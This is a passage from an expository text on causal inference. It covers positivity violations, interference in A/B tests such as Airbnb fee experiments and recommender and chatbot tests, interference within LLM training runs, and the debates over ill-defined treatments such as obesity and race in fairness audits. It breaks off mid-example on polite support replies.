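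An algorithm called PoRT searches for subgroups that violate positivity. It uses regression trees to predict treatment from one variable at a time, and then from pairs of variables. By default, it flags any subgroup that contains at least 5% of the sample and in which fewer than 5% or more than 95% of people received the treatment. When its developers reanalysed four published medical studies, the algorithm found the two violations that the original researchers had reported and ten more suspect subgroups, seven of which seemed clinically plausible.

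Most of the ten came from a study of barbiturates in 1,088 patients with brain injuries. Doctors use these drugs as a last resort against high pressure inside the skull, but many of the patients did not have high pressure when they arrived. Excluding the main problem groups left 173 patients and changed the odds ratio for death from 2.2 (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 4.6) to 1.9 (1.0 to 3.5). The interval narrowed slightly even though most patients had been excluded, which suggests that those patients had added little usable information about the drug's effect.

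The results depend on the thresholds. In the barbiturate study, 5.1% of patients without high pressure received the drug, so the algorithm flagged this group only in combination with other variables. Some flagged groups may also arise by chance in the sample, and it takes a clinician to distinguish them from groups that reflect a treatment rule.

### Changing the question

When comparable cases are missing, researchers can ask about a different population or a different intervention. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill and the other half mildly ill. Doctors treat 98% of the severe patients and 50% of the mild ones. Treatment lowers the death rate by 10 percentage points in severe patients and 2 in mild ones.

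| Approach | What it estimates | Answer in points |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Average effect on all patients | −6 |
| Trimming | Effect on patients with a treatment probability between 0.1 and 0.9 | −2 |
| Overlap weights | Average effect, with most weight on patients whose treatment was least predictable | −2.6 |
| Effect on the untreated | Average effect on patients who did not get the treatment | −2.3 |
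| Incremental intervention | Change in the overall death rate if every patient's odds of treatment doubled | −0.2 |

All five answers are correct, but only the top one measures how much treating everyone would help compared with treating no one. It is also the hardest to estimate, because each untreated severe patient must represent 50 patients.

*Trimming* removes severe patients, which changes the answer unless the effect is the same for everyone. With many variables, it can remove almost the whole sample. In the example with 1,000 traits, only 0.2% of units would remain. The remaining population can also be hard to describe because membership depends on a statistical model. A plain eligibility rule such as "patients with high pressure inside the skull" may discard more records than necessary, but doctors can tell who the result applies to.

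*Overlap weights* avoid a sharp cutoff by weighting each treated patient by their probability of not being treated, and each untreated patient by their probability of being treated. No weight can then exceed one. Severe patients make up half of the hospital's population but only 7% of the weighted population. This weighting is useful for advising doctors about cases on which they currently disagree, but it is little help with the patients they almost always treat.

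Estimating a treatment's effect on the untreated requires only that every kind of untreated patient has treated counterparts. This effect is useful to a hospital deciding whether to extend the treatment to patients who now go without it. Estimating the effect on the treated requires untreated counterparts for every kind of treated patient, so it would not help here because untreated severe patients are so rare.

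An *incremental intervention* changes the chance of treatment without forcing it to 0 or 1. If $e$ is a patient's probability of treatment and $\delta$ multiplies the odds, the new probability is

$$\frac{\delta e}{\delta e + 1 - e}.$$

Doubling every patient's odds of treatment doesn't change who gets it among patients who could never get it or always would. McClean and colleagues explain that estimating the effect of this intervention therefore requires no positivity assumption. But a hospital can't easily order its doctors to double everyone's odds, and the estimate doesn't show what would happen if the hospital treated everyone.

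McClean and colleagues identify a further problem when there are many treatments, such as thousands of dialysis clinics, most of them too far away for any given patient to use. Some interventions that shift patients towards one clinic also change who goes to the others, so one clinic could look better than another because of how patients fared at other clinics. McClean and colleagues propose trimmed estimands that avoid this problem but still require some patients who could plausibly have gone to any of the clinics being compared.

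For policies with many steps, Gottesman and colleagues recommend staying close to what doctors already do. A policy that agrees with doctors 95% of the time would match about 40% of records that each contain 18 independent decisions, compared with 4 in a million at 50% agreement. Researchers can also have the policy offer several acceptable doses, so more records count as matches. With either approach, they can no longer expect to find a radically better treatment in old records and would have to test such a treatment in new patients.

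## No interference between units

Even a randomised trial in new patients relies on the assumption of no interference, that treating one unit does not change another unit's outcome:

$$Y_i(a_1,\dots,a_n) = Y_i(a_i).$$

Without this assumption, unit $i$'s outcome can depend on the treatments of all $n$ units, so with two possible treatments each unit has $2^n$ potential outcomes. The assumption reduces these to two, because each unit's outcome then depends only on its own treatment. Randomizing treatment doesn't ensure that the assumption holds, since units can still compete with, talk to or infect each other.

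A company that tests a change usually wants to know what would happen if it made the change for everybody. Its estimand is the total effect,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[Y_i(1,\dots,1) - Y_i(0,\dots,0)\big].$$

When a test treats half the customers, we observe neither of the two situations in this formula. If there is no interference, that doesn't matter, because each treated customer behaves as she would if everyone were treated.

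### A discount that fills no extra rooms

Suppose 200 customers each want one of a hotel's 100 rooms. The hotel offers a discount to 100 of them, chosen at random. These customers take 70 rooms and the others take 30, so the measured gain is 40 percentage points. But the hotel would fill all its rooms whether everyone or nobody had the discount, so half the customers would get a room either way and the total effect is zero. The discount only moved 20 rooms from one group to the other, and the measured gain includes them twice, as a gain for the customers with the discount and as a loss for the rest.

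The estimated effect on revenue even has the wrong sign. If a room costs \$100 and the discount is \$20, the treated customers spend \$5,600 and the others \$3,000, so the discount seems to raise revenue. But offering it to everyone would cut revenue from \$10,000 to \$8,000. Dhaouadi, Johari and colleagues (2023), in *Price Experimentation*, derive the conditions for this reversal and warn that a company could lower its profits by acting on its own experiment.

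The 40 points do measure a narrower effect, which is how much the discount raises any one customer's chance of getting a room when half of the customers have it.

### Evidence from online marketplaces

Companies commonly assume that customers behave independently so that they can extrapolate from a test to a full launch, as Wang explains in *The Design of A/B Tests in an Online Marketplace*, an eBay article. In 2014 Thomas Blake and Dominic Coey reanalysed an email marketing experiment at eBay and found that this assumption had failed, because customers who got the emails bought things that other customers would otherwise have bought. Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025) report in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization* that ordinary estimates in such cases can be up to twice the true effect.

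Holtz's team measured the problem at Airbnb by running two kinds of experiment at once. For six days in March 2019, Airbnb raised its guest fees on about half of 2.6 million listings and lowered them on the rest. The team had grouped the listings into clusters of up to 1,000 that guests tended to look at in the same search. In a random quarter of the clusters, it assigned the fee separately for each listing. In the others, it used *cluster randomisation*, which gives every listing in a cluster the same treatment, so a guest comparing similar places would mostly see the same fee change.

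| | Individual randomisation | Cluster randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| Listings | 647,377 | 1,955,405 |
| Estimated effect of higher fees on bookings per listing | −0.345 | −0.277 |
| Standard error | 0.013 | 0.012 |

When fees differ between similar listings, guests can switch to the cheaper ones, which exaggerates how much bookings would fall if fees rose generally. Interference accounted for 19.8% of the individually randomised estimate (95% confidence interval, about 11% to 29%). This is a lower bound, because some guests also compare listings from different clusters. Hosts copying each other probably contributed little, since only 21.3% of hosts had looked at another listing in their own area in the previous month.

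Customers at the hotel compete for scarce rooms, whereas the units at Airbnb were listings, which compete for guests. The bias at Airbnb should therefore be larger where guests are scarce. Holtz and colleagues estimated a bias of 29% in areas with few searches per available night and 12% in areas with many, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Their 2020 preprint, *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*, also describes a test of a new algorithm that suggests prices to hosts. Interference accounted for an estimated 54% of the measured loss of bookings, but this estimate was not statistically significant either. Price suggestions change the behaviour of only some hosts, and the experiment could have detected only extremely severe interference.

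### Recommenders that share training data

Recommendation algorithms can interfere with each other even if their users never compete for anything, because platforms often retrain both algorithms on the behaviour of all users during a test. Suppose a new algorithm shows people more unfamiliar videos, and the platform can tell from their clicks which of these are good. The old algorithm learns from those clicks too. Suppose also that people watch 10% of recommended videos when nobody has the new algorithm and 12% when everybody does, and that the rate rises linearly with the share of users who have it. Both groups in a half-and-half test will then watch 11%, so the test will show no effect, although a full launch would add 2 percentage points.

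Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call this *symbiosis bias*. They simulated 100 users choosing among 1,000 items, and in the worst cases an ordinary test exaggerated how often users took up an algorithm's recommendations by nearly a factor of ten. They compared three remedies:

- Cluster randomisation gives similar users the same algorithm. It reduced the bias least and made the estimates less precise.
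- A *data-diverted* experiment trains each algorithm only on its own users' data. Each algorithm then has less data than it would after a launch, and one may suffer more from this than the other.
- A *co-diverted* experiment also divides the items, so each algorithm has fewer to recommend. It generally reduced the bias most in the main simulations.

Brennan and colleagues also analysed a real test in which a large platform promoted recently published content in some countries. Among the other countries, engagement with recent content rose more where people's tastes overlapped with those in the treated countries. This fits symbiosis bias, but they acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully rigorous evidence. Engagement might have changed in similar ways across countries with similar tastes for other reasons.

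The advertising company Dable tried to measure the bias directly in *BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026). It first gave one bidding model all the traffic for two days, so that the model learned only from its own auctions, and then compared it with versions trained on data from a 50/50 test. The cost per click, in local currency, was 19.58 for the reference model, 9.73 for the version trained on both models' data, and 10.74 for the version trained only on its own half. If those figures are right, splitting the data did little to fix the problem. But they come from three days of bidding for one advertiser, and the confidence intervals overlap widely (13.33 to 32.16 for the reference model and 5.95 to 20.08 for the version with shared data).

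Parts of a platform besides training data can affect a test. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (Zheng and Zhao, 2025), from the games company Roblox, defines the bias as the effect measured with a share $\rho$ of users treated minus the effect of a full launch. Zheng and Zhao expect it to be negative when $\rho$ is small, because creators have little reason to adapt to an algorithm that few people use. A new thumbnail format had no significant effect in tests before each of two launches, but later analysis showed a gain after both. The paper gives no effect sizes and few details of that analysis, so other changes on the platform could explain the gain.

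### Tests of chatbots and other AI products

Keeping the treated group small protects the control group from interference, but it doesn't show what a full launch would do. If the hotel offered its discount to one customer, her chance of getting a room might rise from 50% to 90% while the chances of the other 199 barely changed. The measured gain would again be 40 points, and a discount for everyone would still have no effect. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) defends a series of generative AI experiments at an online retailer with the common argument that the treated group is too small to affect anyone else.

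With chatbots, one response can affect the same user's next request. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of two chatbots that draft emails. Both write a usable draft for 90% of routine requests, but the newer one's drafts are more often excellent, which encourages users to bring it difficult requests. It handles 70% of those, compared with 30% for the older one. Yet the newer chatbot succeeds on 72% of users' second requests and the older one on 83%, because the newer one receives more difficult requests. Of the 90 users in each group who continue, 80 ask the newer chatbot for something difficult, and only 10 ask the older one.

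Whether this counts as interference depends on the unit. If the unit is a request, there is interference, because the treatment of one request affects the outcome of the next. If the unit is a user, there is no interference as long as users don't influence each other, and the test correctly measures how often people succeed at whatever they choose to ask. A company would be wrong to conclude from the result that the older chatbot is better at a given set of requests.

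People who work with an algorithm can also carry an effect from one case to the next. Suppose a court shows a judge computer-generated risk scores in randomly chosen cases. If the judge comes to trust or ignore the scores, showing them in earlier cases affects the decisions in later ones. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) proves that this violates the no-interference assumption. Randomising judges instead of cases would avoid the problem, but a court has far fewer judges than cases.

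Shared computing services can also cause interference between groups. Many language-model providers store text that a program has recently sent and charge less for reusing it. In the coding-agent experiments in *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026), reading stored text cost a tenth of the normal input price and storing it cost 1.25 times that price. If two groups of runs start with the same text and share the store, the storage charge may fall on a run in one group and make a run in the other cheaper. Weinberger and Hozez randomised the order of runs within blocks so that no group would consistently go last.

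### Effects within a single training run

Researchers who can't afford to train a large language model twice sometimes look for comparisons within one training run. To study memorisation, they can treat documents as the units, inclusion in the training data as the treatment, and the model's error in predicting a document's text as the outcome. But training on one document changes the model's parameters, the numbers it uses to process every other document. König and colleagues conclude that this makes the assumption of no interference doubtful, and they found that researchers had discussed this assumption much less than exchangeability.

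Suppose two newspapers report the same event. A model's error on either article is 3.0 if it trains on neither, 2.5 if it trains only on the other article, and 2.0 if it trains only on the article itself. A study that includes one article and holds out the other will find errors of 2.0 and 2.5, and so estimate an effect of 0.5. That is the right figure for adding an article to a dataset that already contains the other. But including the article lowers the error by 1.0 compared with training on neither, so a company deciding whether to remove all coverage of the event should not rely on the 0.5 estimate.

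Pietro Lesci and others used difference-in-differences to study memorisation, comparing the change in error on documents the model has trained on with the change on documents it hasn't. Suppose the error falls from 3.2 to 2.6 on the included documents and from 3.1 to 2.9 on the others. The estimated effect is a fall of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. This assumes that the error on both groups would have changed equally without training on the included documents. With interference, that training may also have caused part of the 0.2 fall on the other documents. If it caused half, the error on both groups would have fallen by only 0.1 without it, and the effect on the included documents is a fall of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

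The same team's comparison of word pieces on either side of the vocabulary cutoff does not account for shared parameters either. Giving one piece its own token can also change how the tokenizer splits other words, and therefore how often the remaining pieces appear in training.

*Influence functions* estimate what would happen without a given document, so they need no control group. They approximate removing the document by slightly reducing its weight in training. If the model has trained on $n$ documents, removing document $z$ changes the error $\ell$ on document $z'$ by about

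$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla \ell(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z).$$

Each $\nabla\ell$ measures how the error on a document changes with small changes in the parameters, and $H$ is the curvature of the average error. The method works well for simple models such as linear regression, but König and colleagues report that its assumptions fail for the largest language models. The formula allows one document to affect another, but it estimates the effect of removing only one at a time. If a dataset contains two copies of an article, removing either may change little because the other remains. Adding the two influences would greatly understate the effect of removing both.

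Researchers who control the training run can insert *canaries*, artificial data used only to test what the model retains. Thomas Steinke and others toss a coin to decide whether each canary goes into the training data, then guess from the finished model which ones did. With 1,000 canaries and a model that retains nothing about them, about 500 guesses will be right, and the chance that more than 550 will be right is less than one in a thousand. Interference can't make such a model appear to leak data, because the guesses would still be no better than coin tosses. But it can affect the measured size of a leak, since training on one canary may change how well the model retains another. For example, the model might retain each of a thousand canaries less well than it would retain a single canary.

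Martin Pawelczyk and others use random noise as canaries. The model's output has an expected dot product of exactly zero with noise that never went into training, so they know the control outcome mathematically, whatever else the model trained on. The canaries that did go into training share the model's parameters, so they can still interfere with each other. Adding more canaries makes the estimates more precise but changes the model more. König and colleagues cite accuracy losses ranging from negligible for random noise to 5% for Steinke's method.

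### What the remedies cost

Cluster randomisation works well if the clusters contain most of the interference. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026), a study from the video app Kuaishou, found that in simulated social networks, clustering reduced bias by 87% to 89% when about 95% of sharing stayed within the same experimental group. In real networks, more of the interference usually crosses between clusters.

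Clustering makes the estimate less precise. At Airbnb, the clustered experiment needed three times as many listings to reach about the same standard error. If each cluster has $m$ units and the outcomes of units in the same cluster have correlation $r$, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of roughly $1+(m-1)r$. Airbnb's clusters contained 328 listings on average, so a correlation of only 0.005 would multiply the variance by 2.6. In a training run, a cluster might be all the articles about one event, which would be included or excluded together. That would deal with interference between near-copies, but documents in different clusters could still interfere with each other because they train the same model parameters.

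A *switchback* experiment treats the whole market in some periods and nobody in others. All customers face the same conditions at any moment, but the effects of one period can carry over into the next. Holtz and colleagues consider the design a poor fit for Airbnb, whose guests often return to the site over days or weeks before booking. Longer periods reduce carryover but leave fewer periods to compare, and even a two-week test that switches daily has only 14 periods.

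Adjusting the estimates after an experiment is a weak substitute for designing the experiment better. In simulations for *Design-Aware Variance Reduction for Switchback Experiments* (2026), spillovers between neighbouring areas biased a simple comparison by −8.3 and a version of double machine learning by −7.8. Strong carryover produced a bias of about −38 and could reverse the sign of the estimate.

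Researchers can also model the interference. An *exposure model* describes how a unit's outcome depends on the treatments of the units around it. Holtz and colleagues discuss a simple one,

$$Y_i = \alpha_i + \beta Z_i + \gamma\rho_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $Z_i$ is 1 if unit $i$ gets the treatment and 0 otherwise, $\rho_i$ is the share of its competitors who get it, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. The total effect is $\beta+\gamma$. To estimate both parts, a hotel chain could offer the discount to different shares of customers at three similar hotels, each with 200 customers and 100 rooms.

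| Share offered the discount | Treated customers who get a room | Other customers who get a room | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| 50% | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| 75% | 60% | 20% | 40 points |

These figures fit $\beta = 40$ and $\gamma = -40$, so the total effect is zero. Zheng and Zhao suggest increasing the treated share in stages and checking whether the measured effect changes. Here the measured effect would stay at 40 points at every stage, and the interference would show only in the falling success rates of both groups.

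The model has to be right about who competes with whom and about the shape of the relationship, because no hotel in the table was observed with everyone treated or with no one treated. Dhaouadi and colleagues can completely remove the bias from an experiment that treats half the units, but only within their own model of the market. Researchers could avoid assuming a shape by using only listings that got the same treatment as all their competitors. But if each listing has ten competitors and a coin toss decides each treatment, only one listing in 2,048 will be in the treatment group along with all its competitors.

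## Well-defined interventions

Writing a patient's outcome as $Y(a)$ assumes that other patients' treatments don't affect her and that her outcome would be the same however she came to receive treatment $a$. If she would survive an operation by one surgeon and die after the same operation by another, $Y(\text{surgery})$ has no single value, and the consistency assumption links her recorded outcome to an undefined quantity.

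VanderWeele and Hernán (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, write the potential outcome as $Y(a,k)$, where $k$ is the version of treatment $a$. Researchers can ignore the versions if $Y(a,k)=Y(a,k')$ for every pair of versions $k$ and $k'$. This condition, called *treatment variation irrelevance*, can hold for one outcome and fail for another. For example, the choice of surgeon might affect a patient's survival but not her bill.

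Even a precise definition doesn't help if nobody in the data got the treatment it describes. Hernán and Robins imagine a study of heart transplants by surgeons who have done at least ten in the past five years, using records in which every surgeon has done between five and nine. The researchers could assume surgeons learn nothing relevant after their fifth transplant, which may be reasonable. The study would be much harder to defend if every surgeon in the records had done only one.

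### What an observed contrast averages over

Let $K$ be the version each person got, so that knowing $K$ is enough to know $A$. Among treated people with the same measured variables $L$,

$$
\begin{aligned}
E[Y\mid A=1,L=l] &= \sum_k E[Y\mid K=k,L=l]\,P(K=k\mid A=1,L=l)\\
&= \sum_k E[Y(k)\mid L=l]\,P(K=k\mid A=1,L=l).
\end{aligned}
$$

The top line splits the treated people by version. The bottom line requires exchangeability and consistency for each version. Doing the same for $A=0$, subtracting, and averaging over $L$ turns the left side into the adjustment formula and gives

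$$\sum_{l}\sum_k E[Y(k)\mid L=l]\,\big\{P(K=k\mid A=1,L=l)-P(K=k\mid A=0,L=l)\big\}\,P(L=l).$$

This is the result of an imaginary trial in which each person in the treatment arm gets a version drawn at random from those that similar treated people got, and the control arm works the same way. The probabilities in braces describe how often people got each version in the past, and a new policy may change them.

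Suppose that 10% of obese people die within ten years if their weight stays the same, 6% if they lose weight by exercising, and 12% if they lose it by crash dieting. Suppose also that the people in these three groups are otherwise alike, so there is no confounding.

| | Share who exercise | Share who crash diet | Death rate after weight loss | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the records | 80% | 20% | 7.2% | −2.8 |
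| People under a new policy | 20% | 80% | 10.8% | +0.8 |

A study of the records would correctly report that people who lost weight died less often because of what they did to lose it. If an insurer responded to this finding by paying customers to reach a target weight within two months, most of them might go on crash diets, and more of them would die.

Randomised trials can disagree for the same reason. Hernán and Robins describe two trials of an operation with identical populations and the same protocol, which didn't specify how to match patients with surgeons. In one, high-risk patients went to experienced surgeons and almost nobody died. In the other, surgeons were assigned without regard to risk, and many high-risk patients died after inexperienced surgeons operated on them.

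An average over versions can still be what a decision-maker needs. A patient who can choose whether to have surgery, but not who performs it, wants to know how patients do with the surgeons the hospital assigns. VanderWeele and Hernán show that researchers can estimate this without any data on versions, but must adjust for whatever affects both the treatment and its version, such as a health plan that determines who gets surgery and from whom, even if the plan has no other influence on survival. A finding that treatment is better than control always refers to the current way of assigning versions.

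VanderWeele and Hernán analysed data on 229 older adults in Chicago. After adjustment, those who scored above 35 on a loneliness scale from 20 to 80 later scored 2.44 points higher on a 60-point depression scale than the others (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 4.85). To read this difference as an effect, one has to imagine a trial that assigns people random levels of loneliness from above or below 35. Nobody could run such a trial, and it is hard to know which confounders to adjust for when nobody can say what the underlying treatment is.

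### Whether obesity shortens life

Obesity is a state like loneliness, and many observational studies have reported that it has a strong effect on mortality. Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, argue that these studies don't ask a well-defined question. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A causal effect compares what would happen to the same people under different interventions.
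2. Nobody can set a person's body mass index (BMI, a measure of weight relative to height) directly. It changes through exercise, diet and other means.
3. These means can affect mortality in ways that have nothing to do with BMI, so the same person might live or die at a BMI of 20 depending on how she reached it.
4. An observational study records people's BMI but not how they reached it.
5. The outcome "at a BMI of 20" therefore has no single value, consistency fails, and the effect of obesity is ill-defined.

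Hernán and Robins illustrate the third step with Zeus, who gains 20 kilograms by age 40. In one universe he gains the weight by exercising less and has a fatal heart attack at 49. In another he gains it by eating more and has no fatal heart attack before 50.

Hernán and Taubman also describe a thought experiment, which Jones (2024) summarises in *Paper 1*. Three randomised trials test ways to reduce obesity, one with exercise, one with a diet and one with both. BMI and mortality fall in all three, but mortality falls by different amounts. Each trial estimates the effect of its programme, not the effect of obesity itself. An observational study then reports a single figure that appears to be the effect of obesity.

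To defend that figure, the researchers could assume that every way of changing BMI has the same effect on mortality, which is unlikely. Or they could interpret it as the effect of an intervention that changes the causes of BMI in the proportions found among people who are not obese, but nobody could carry out that intervention. The vagueness also makes exchangeability and positivity harder to satisfy, because many things affect both weight and death, and adjusting for all of them leaves few comparable people.

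*Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that this reasoning would also stop epidemiologists from treating high cholesterol, high blood pressure or a BRCA1 gene variant as causes, which they have done with great success. The objection is weaker for genes, because Hernán and Robins require only that experts agree on what the intervention would be, not that it be feasible. They accept that the effects of gene variants were well enough defined before anyone could edit a gene.

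### Pearl's reply

Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, answers that Hernán and Taubman confuse a state with the means of producing it. In his notation, $P(\text{death}\mid do(\text{obesity}=x))$ is the probability of death under a minimal, hypothetical change that sets obesity to $x$ and affects only what responds to obesity. The expression doesn't include diet or exercise, so its value can't depend on which of them produced the change. Consistency then follows from the definition of a counterfactual, so researchers don't have to assume it.

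His best example is tyre pressure. Nobody can change the pressure in a tyre without changing the volume, the temperature or the amount of gas, yet it makes sense to ask how pressure affects the bumpiness of a ride. Smoking is another example, since a government can ban cigarette advertising but can't simply stop people smoking, and researchers still want to know the effect of smoking on cancer. That effect is more stable from one country to another than the effect of advertising, and is useful for judging many policies at once. For example, if smoking didn't cause cancer, there would be no point in raising cigarette taxes to prevent it.

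In the weight example, suppose that losing weight itself lowers the death rate by 2 percentage points, that exercise lowers it by another 2, and that crash dieting raises it by 4. These effects produce the death rates of 6% with exercise and 12% with crash dieting. Pearl's effect of weight loss is then −2 points however people lose the weight, so he is right that it can have a definite value.

But the records don't identify it. The death rates would be the same if losing weight did nothing, exercise lowered the rate by 4 points and crash dieting raised it by 2. Data on people who exercised without losing weight would help, because their death rate would be 8% in one case and 6% in the other, provided exercise has the same effect whether or not people lose weight.

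Tyre pressure causes no such trouble because we know that the ride depends on the pressure and hardly at all on how it got there. A researcher would have to find out whether the same is true of obesity. Pearl says that BMI is a coarse proxy and that a proper description of obesity would contain many factors. He also accepts that the effect of a diet is a different quantity from the effect of obesity. So a biologist has good reason to study Pearl's estimand, but an insurer choosing a programme needs Hernán and Taubman's.

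Most treatments are less well defined than taking a pill but better defined than a state that can come about in many ways. *Estimating the causal effects of income on health* argues that perhaps no exposure in epidemiology satisfies consistency in the strictest sense, and that researchers should state which kinds of change their estimate covers. For example, a pay rise and a lottery win both increase income, but the pay rise might also come with longer working hours.

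### Counterfactual fairness

Computer scientists face this problem when they ask whether a model treats people differently because of their race or sex, which no experimenter can assign. In 2017 Matt Kusner, Joshua Loftus and others proposed *counterfactual fairness*. A prediction about someone is fair in this sense if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. If $A$ is the person's group, $X$ their other recorded features and $\hat Y$ the prediction, this requires

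$$P(\hat Y(a)=y\mid X=x,A=a)=P(\hat Y(a')=y\mid X=x,A=a)$$

for every prediction $y$ and every other group $a'$. Checking it takes a causal model of how group membership affects the features. The researcher infers a person's unrecorded traits from their record, changes the group, and recalculates the features and the prediction.

Suppose an employer ranks applicants by a test score, and that members of group 1 score 10 points lower than their ability warrants because they had less access to coaching. An applicant from group 1 who scored 60 would have scored 70 in group 0. A model that uses only the test score is therefore unfair, even though it does not use group membership. It becomes fair if it uses group membership to add 10 points to the scores of group 1.

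All of this depends on the causal model. Perhaps the groups merely tend to live in different neighbourhoods, and access to coaching depends on the neighbourhood. Changing the applicant's group and nothing else would then leave her score at 60, and the model that uses only the test score would be fair. Both accounts can fit the same records, so the records don't identify whether the model is fair.

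Other methods separate the paths by which group membership affects a decision. Phenomenal World (2019) describes how they switch race between white and black at the top of a causal diagram, follow the effect down each path, and keep only the effects along paths someone has judged fair. The standard illustration is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. Berkeley admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. This overall gap arose because women applied more often to the competitive departments. Within departments, the gap vanished or slightly favoured women. Pearl draws one arrow from sex to admission, which he treats as discrimination, and a separate path through choice of department.

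### Whether race and sex can change while the rest stays fixed

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to *modularity*, the assumption behind such diagrams that one can alter any arrow without altering the others. In the Berkeley diagram, modularity implies that one could cut the link between sex and the choice of department without changing what "sex" is or its other effects.

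They argue by analogy with religion. A diagram might show being Catholic as a cause of going to Mass on Sundays and of believing that the Pope is infallible. Under modularity, every Catholic could go to synagogue on Saturdays instead, and "Catholic" would keep its meaning and all its other effects. This is absurd because those practices and beliefs are part of what Catholicism is rather than effects of it, much as two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom make up a water molecule rather than cause it.

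Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that sex and race as social categories are like this too. In their view, part of being a man or a woman in our society is that people regard mathematics as a subject for men. If men and women chose departments in the same way, the meaning of the categories would have changed, so one can't remove the link from sex to department choice in the diagram while holding sex fixed. They propose drawing diagrams of what makes up a category and using them to argue about which practices wrong its members.

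In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019), Kohler-Hausmann rejects the idea that discrimination is the "treatment effect of race". In her view, calling an act discriminatory both describes and condemns it, so a causal estimate can't establish discrimination without an account of what the category is and a moral theory of what its members are owed. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023) applies this criticism to Pearl's statement that an employment case depends on what the employer would have done had the employee been of a different race and everything else the same. If race shapes where people live, study and work, "everything else the same" doesn't describe a person of another race.

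The objection is strong against counterfactuals that change someone's race or sex and trace the consequences through a whole life. The causal model has to specify what that life would have been like, and no data could settle this. The objection is weaker when the question is how one decision-maker treats one application. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann grant that we can easily tell an employer that a candidate is Catholic but never goes to Mass, and see how the employer responds, but they deny that this isolates the effect of Catholicism in society.

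Loftus, who helped invent counterfactual fairness, calls objections about manipulation a reasonable criticism of causal models in particular. But he points out that doubts about whether a column labelled "race" measures anything coherent apply equally to models that only predict.

### Perceived race and signals of race

Researchers can keep the causal question by changing the treatment. In 2011, James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed studying the effect of *perceived* race. The unit is then a decision, and the treatment is what the decision-maker believes about the applicant's race. Hernán and Robins make a similar point about obesity. If the outcome is whether an employer invites an applicant to an interview after seeing their photograph, the treatment is obesity as the employer perceives it, and how the applicant gained the weight may be irrelevant.

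Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson (2014) suggested that health studies interpret some estimates as the part of a racial gap that would remain if the groups had the same distribution of income, education or other social conditions. This interpretation involves intervening on social conditions, which governments can change, and doesn't require imagining a change in a person's race.

*Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2023) starts from experiments in which researchers send employers similar résumés under different names. In a well-known 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan randomly assigned stereotypically white or black names to résumés, and the names affected who got a callback. Weinberger says that such experiments manipulate a *signal* of race. The signal works only because employers treat names as information about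 race. An employer who knew that the names were random would learn nothing from them.

He thinks this describes the experiment better than perceived race does, because nobody needs to know how many people sat on the hiring committee or when each of them formed a belief. It also avoids irrelevant counterfactuals. Even if someone could change a person's race before birth, the result wouldn't tell us whether an employer discriminated against her last week, because with a different life she might never have applied for the job.

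Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, ask what a perception of race contains. Suppose a prosecutor who believes that a defendant is Black also tends to believe that he is poor. If beliefs about poverty are part of perceiving race, adjusting for them removes some of the treatment, but if they are separate, failing to adjust for them leaves a confounder. Researchers often adjust for certain facts because they think it is fair for decision-makers to consider them. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to state and defend that judgment, but don't claim that empirical tests of discrimination are impossible.

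### Name-swapping audits of hiring models

A hiring model makes the experiment easier, because an auditor can run it on the same résumé twice and change only the name. The effect of those names on the model's scores is therefore identified, without any assumption about how applicants come to have their names. (If the scores vary at random, the auditor can average several runs.)

The effect of race is another matter. Suppose a model gives the following average scores to the same set of résumés:

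| Names | Common in affluent families | Common in poor families |
|---|---|---|
| Associated with white applicants | 72 | 66 |
| Associated with Black applicants | 70 | 64 |

An auditor who balances the lists for family background finds a gap of 2 points. Another auditor picks typical-sounding names and gets a list of white names that is 80% affluent and a list of Black names that is 80% poor. The averages are then 70.8 and 65.2, a gap of 5.6. Both auditors have correctly measured the effect of their own lists. The names are versions of the treatment, and each auditor averages over the versions they chose.

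Someone who regards class as a confounder will prefer the figure of 2 points, while someone who thinks that an association with poverty is part of how society treats Black people may prefer 5.6. More runs of the model cannot settle this, because the disagreement is about what "race" includes. A name swap also does not establish that some value inside the model represents race. That requires separate evidence.

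The critics are therefore right that an audit doesn't identify "the effect of race", but Weinberger is right that audits are still useful. A name has no bearing on whether someone can do a job, so an employer has a moral reason to fix either gap, even if people disagree about which one is the effect of race. Auditors should publish the list of names they use, since another list might give a different result.

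A gap of zero would be less informative, because the model's scores could be unaffected by names and still be lower for people from certain colleges or neighbourhoods, which the swap leaves unchanged. Weinberger makes a similar point about employers. Earlier discrimination can leave a candidate with fewer qualifications, and redlining relies on indirect proxies for race.

### Treatments made of text

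Texts longer than a name have many more properties that can change together. Suppose a company wants to know whether politeness makes customers happier with its support replies. It sends a random half of customers the original reply and the other half a version that a language model has rewritten to be "more polite". Satisfaction is 60% with the original replies and 70% with the rewritten ones.

But the rewritten replies are also longer, because in 80% of cases the model added an explanation of what had gone wrong. Suppose satisfaction depends on the two properties like this:

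| | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 60% | 70% |
| Polite wording | 62% | 72% |

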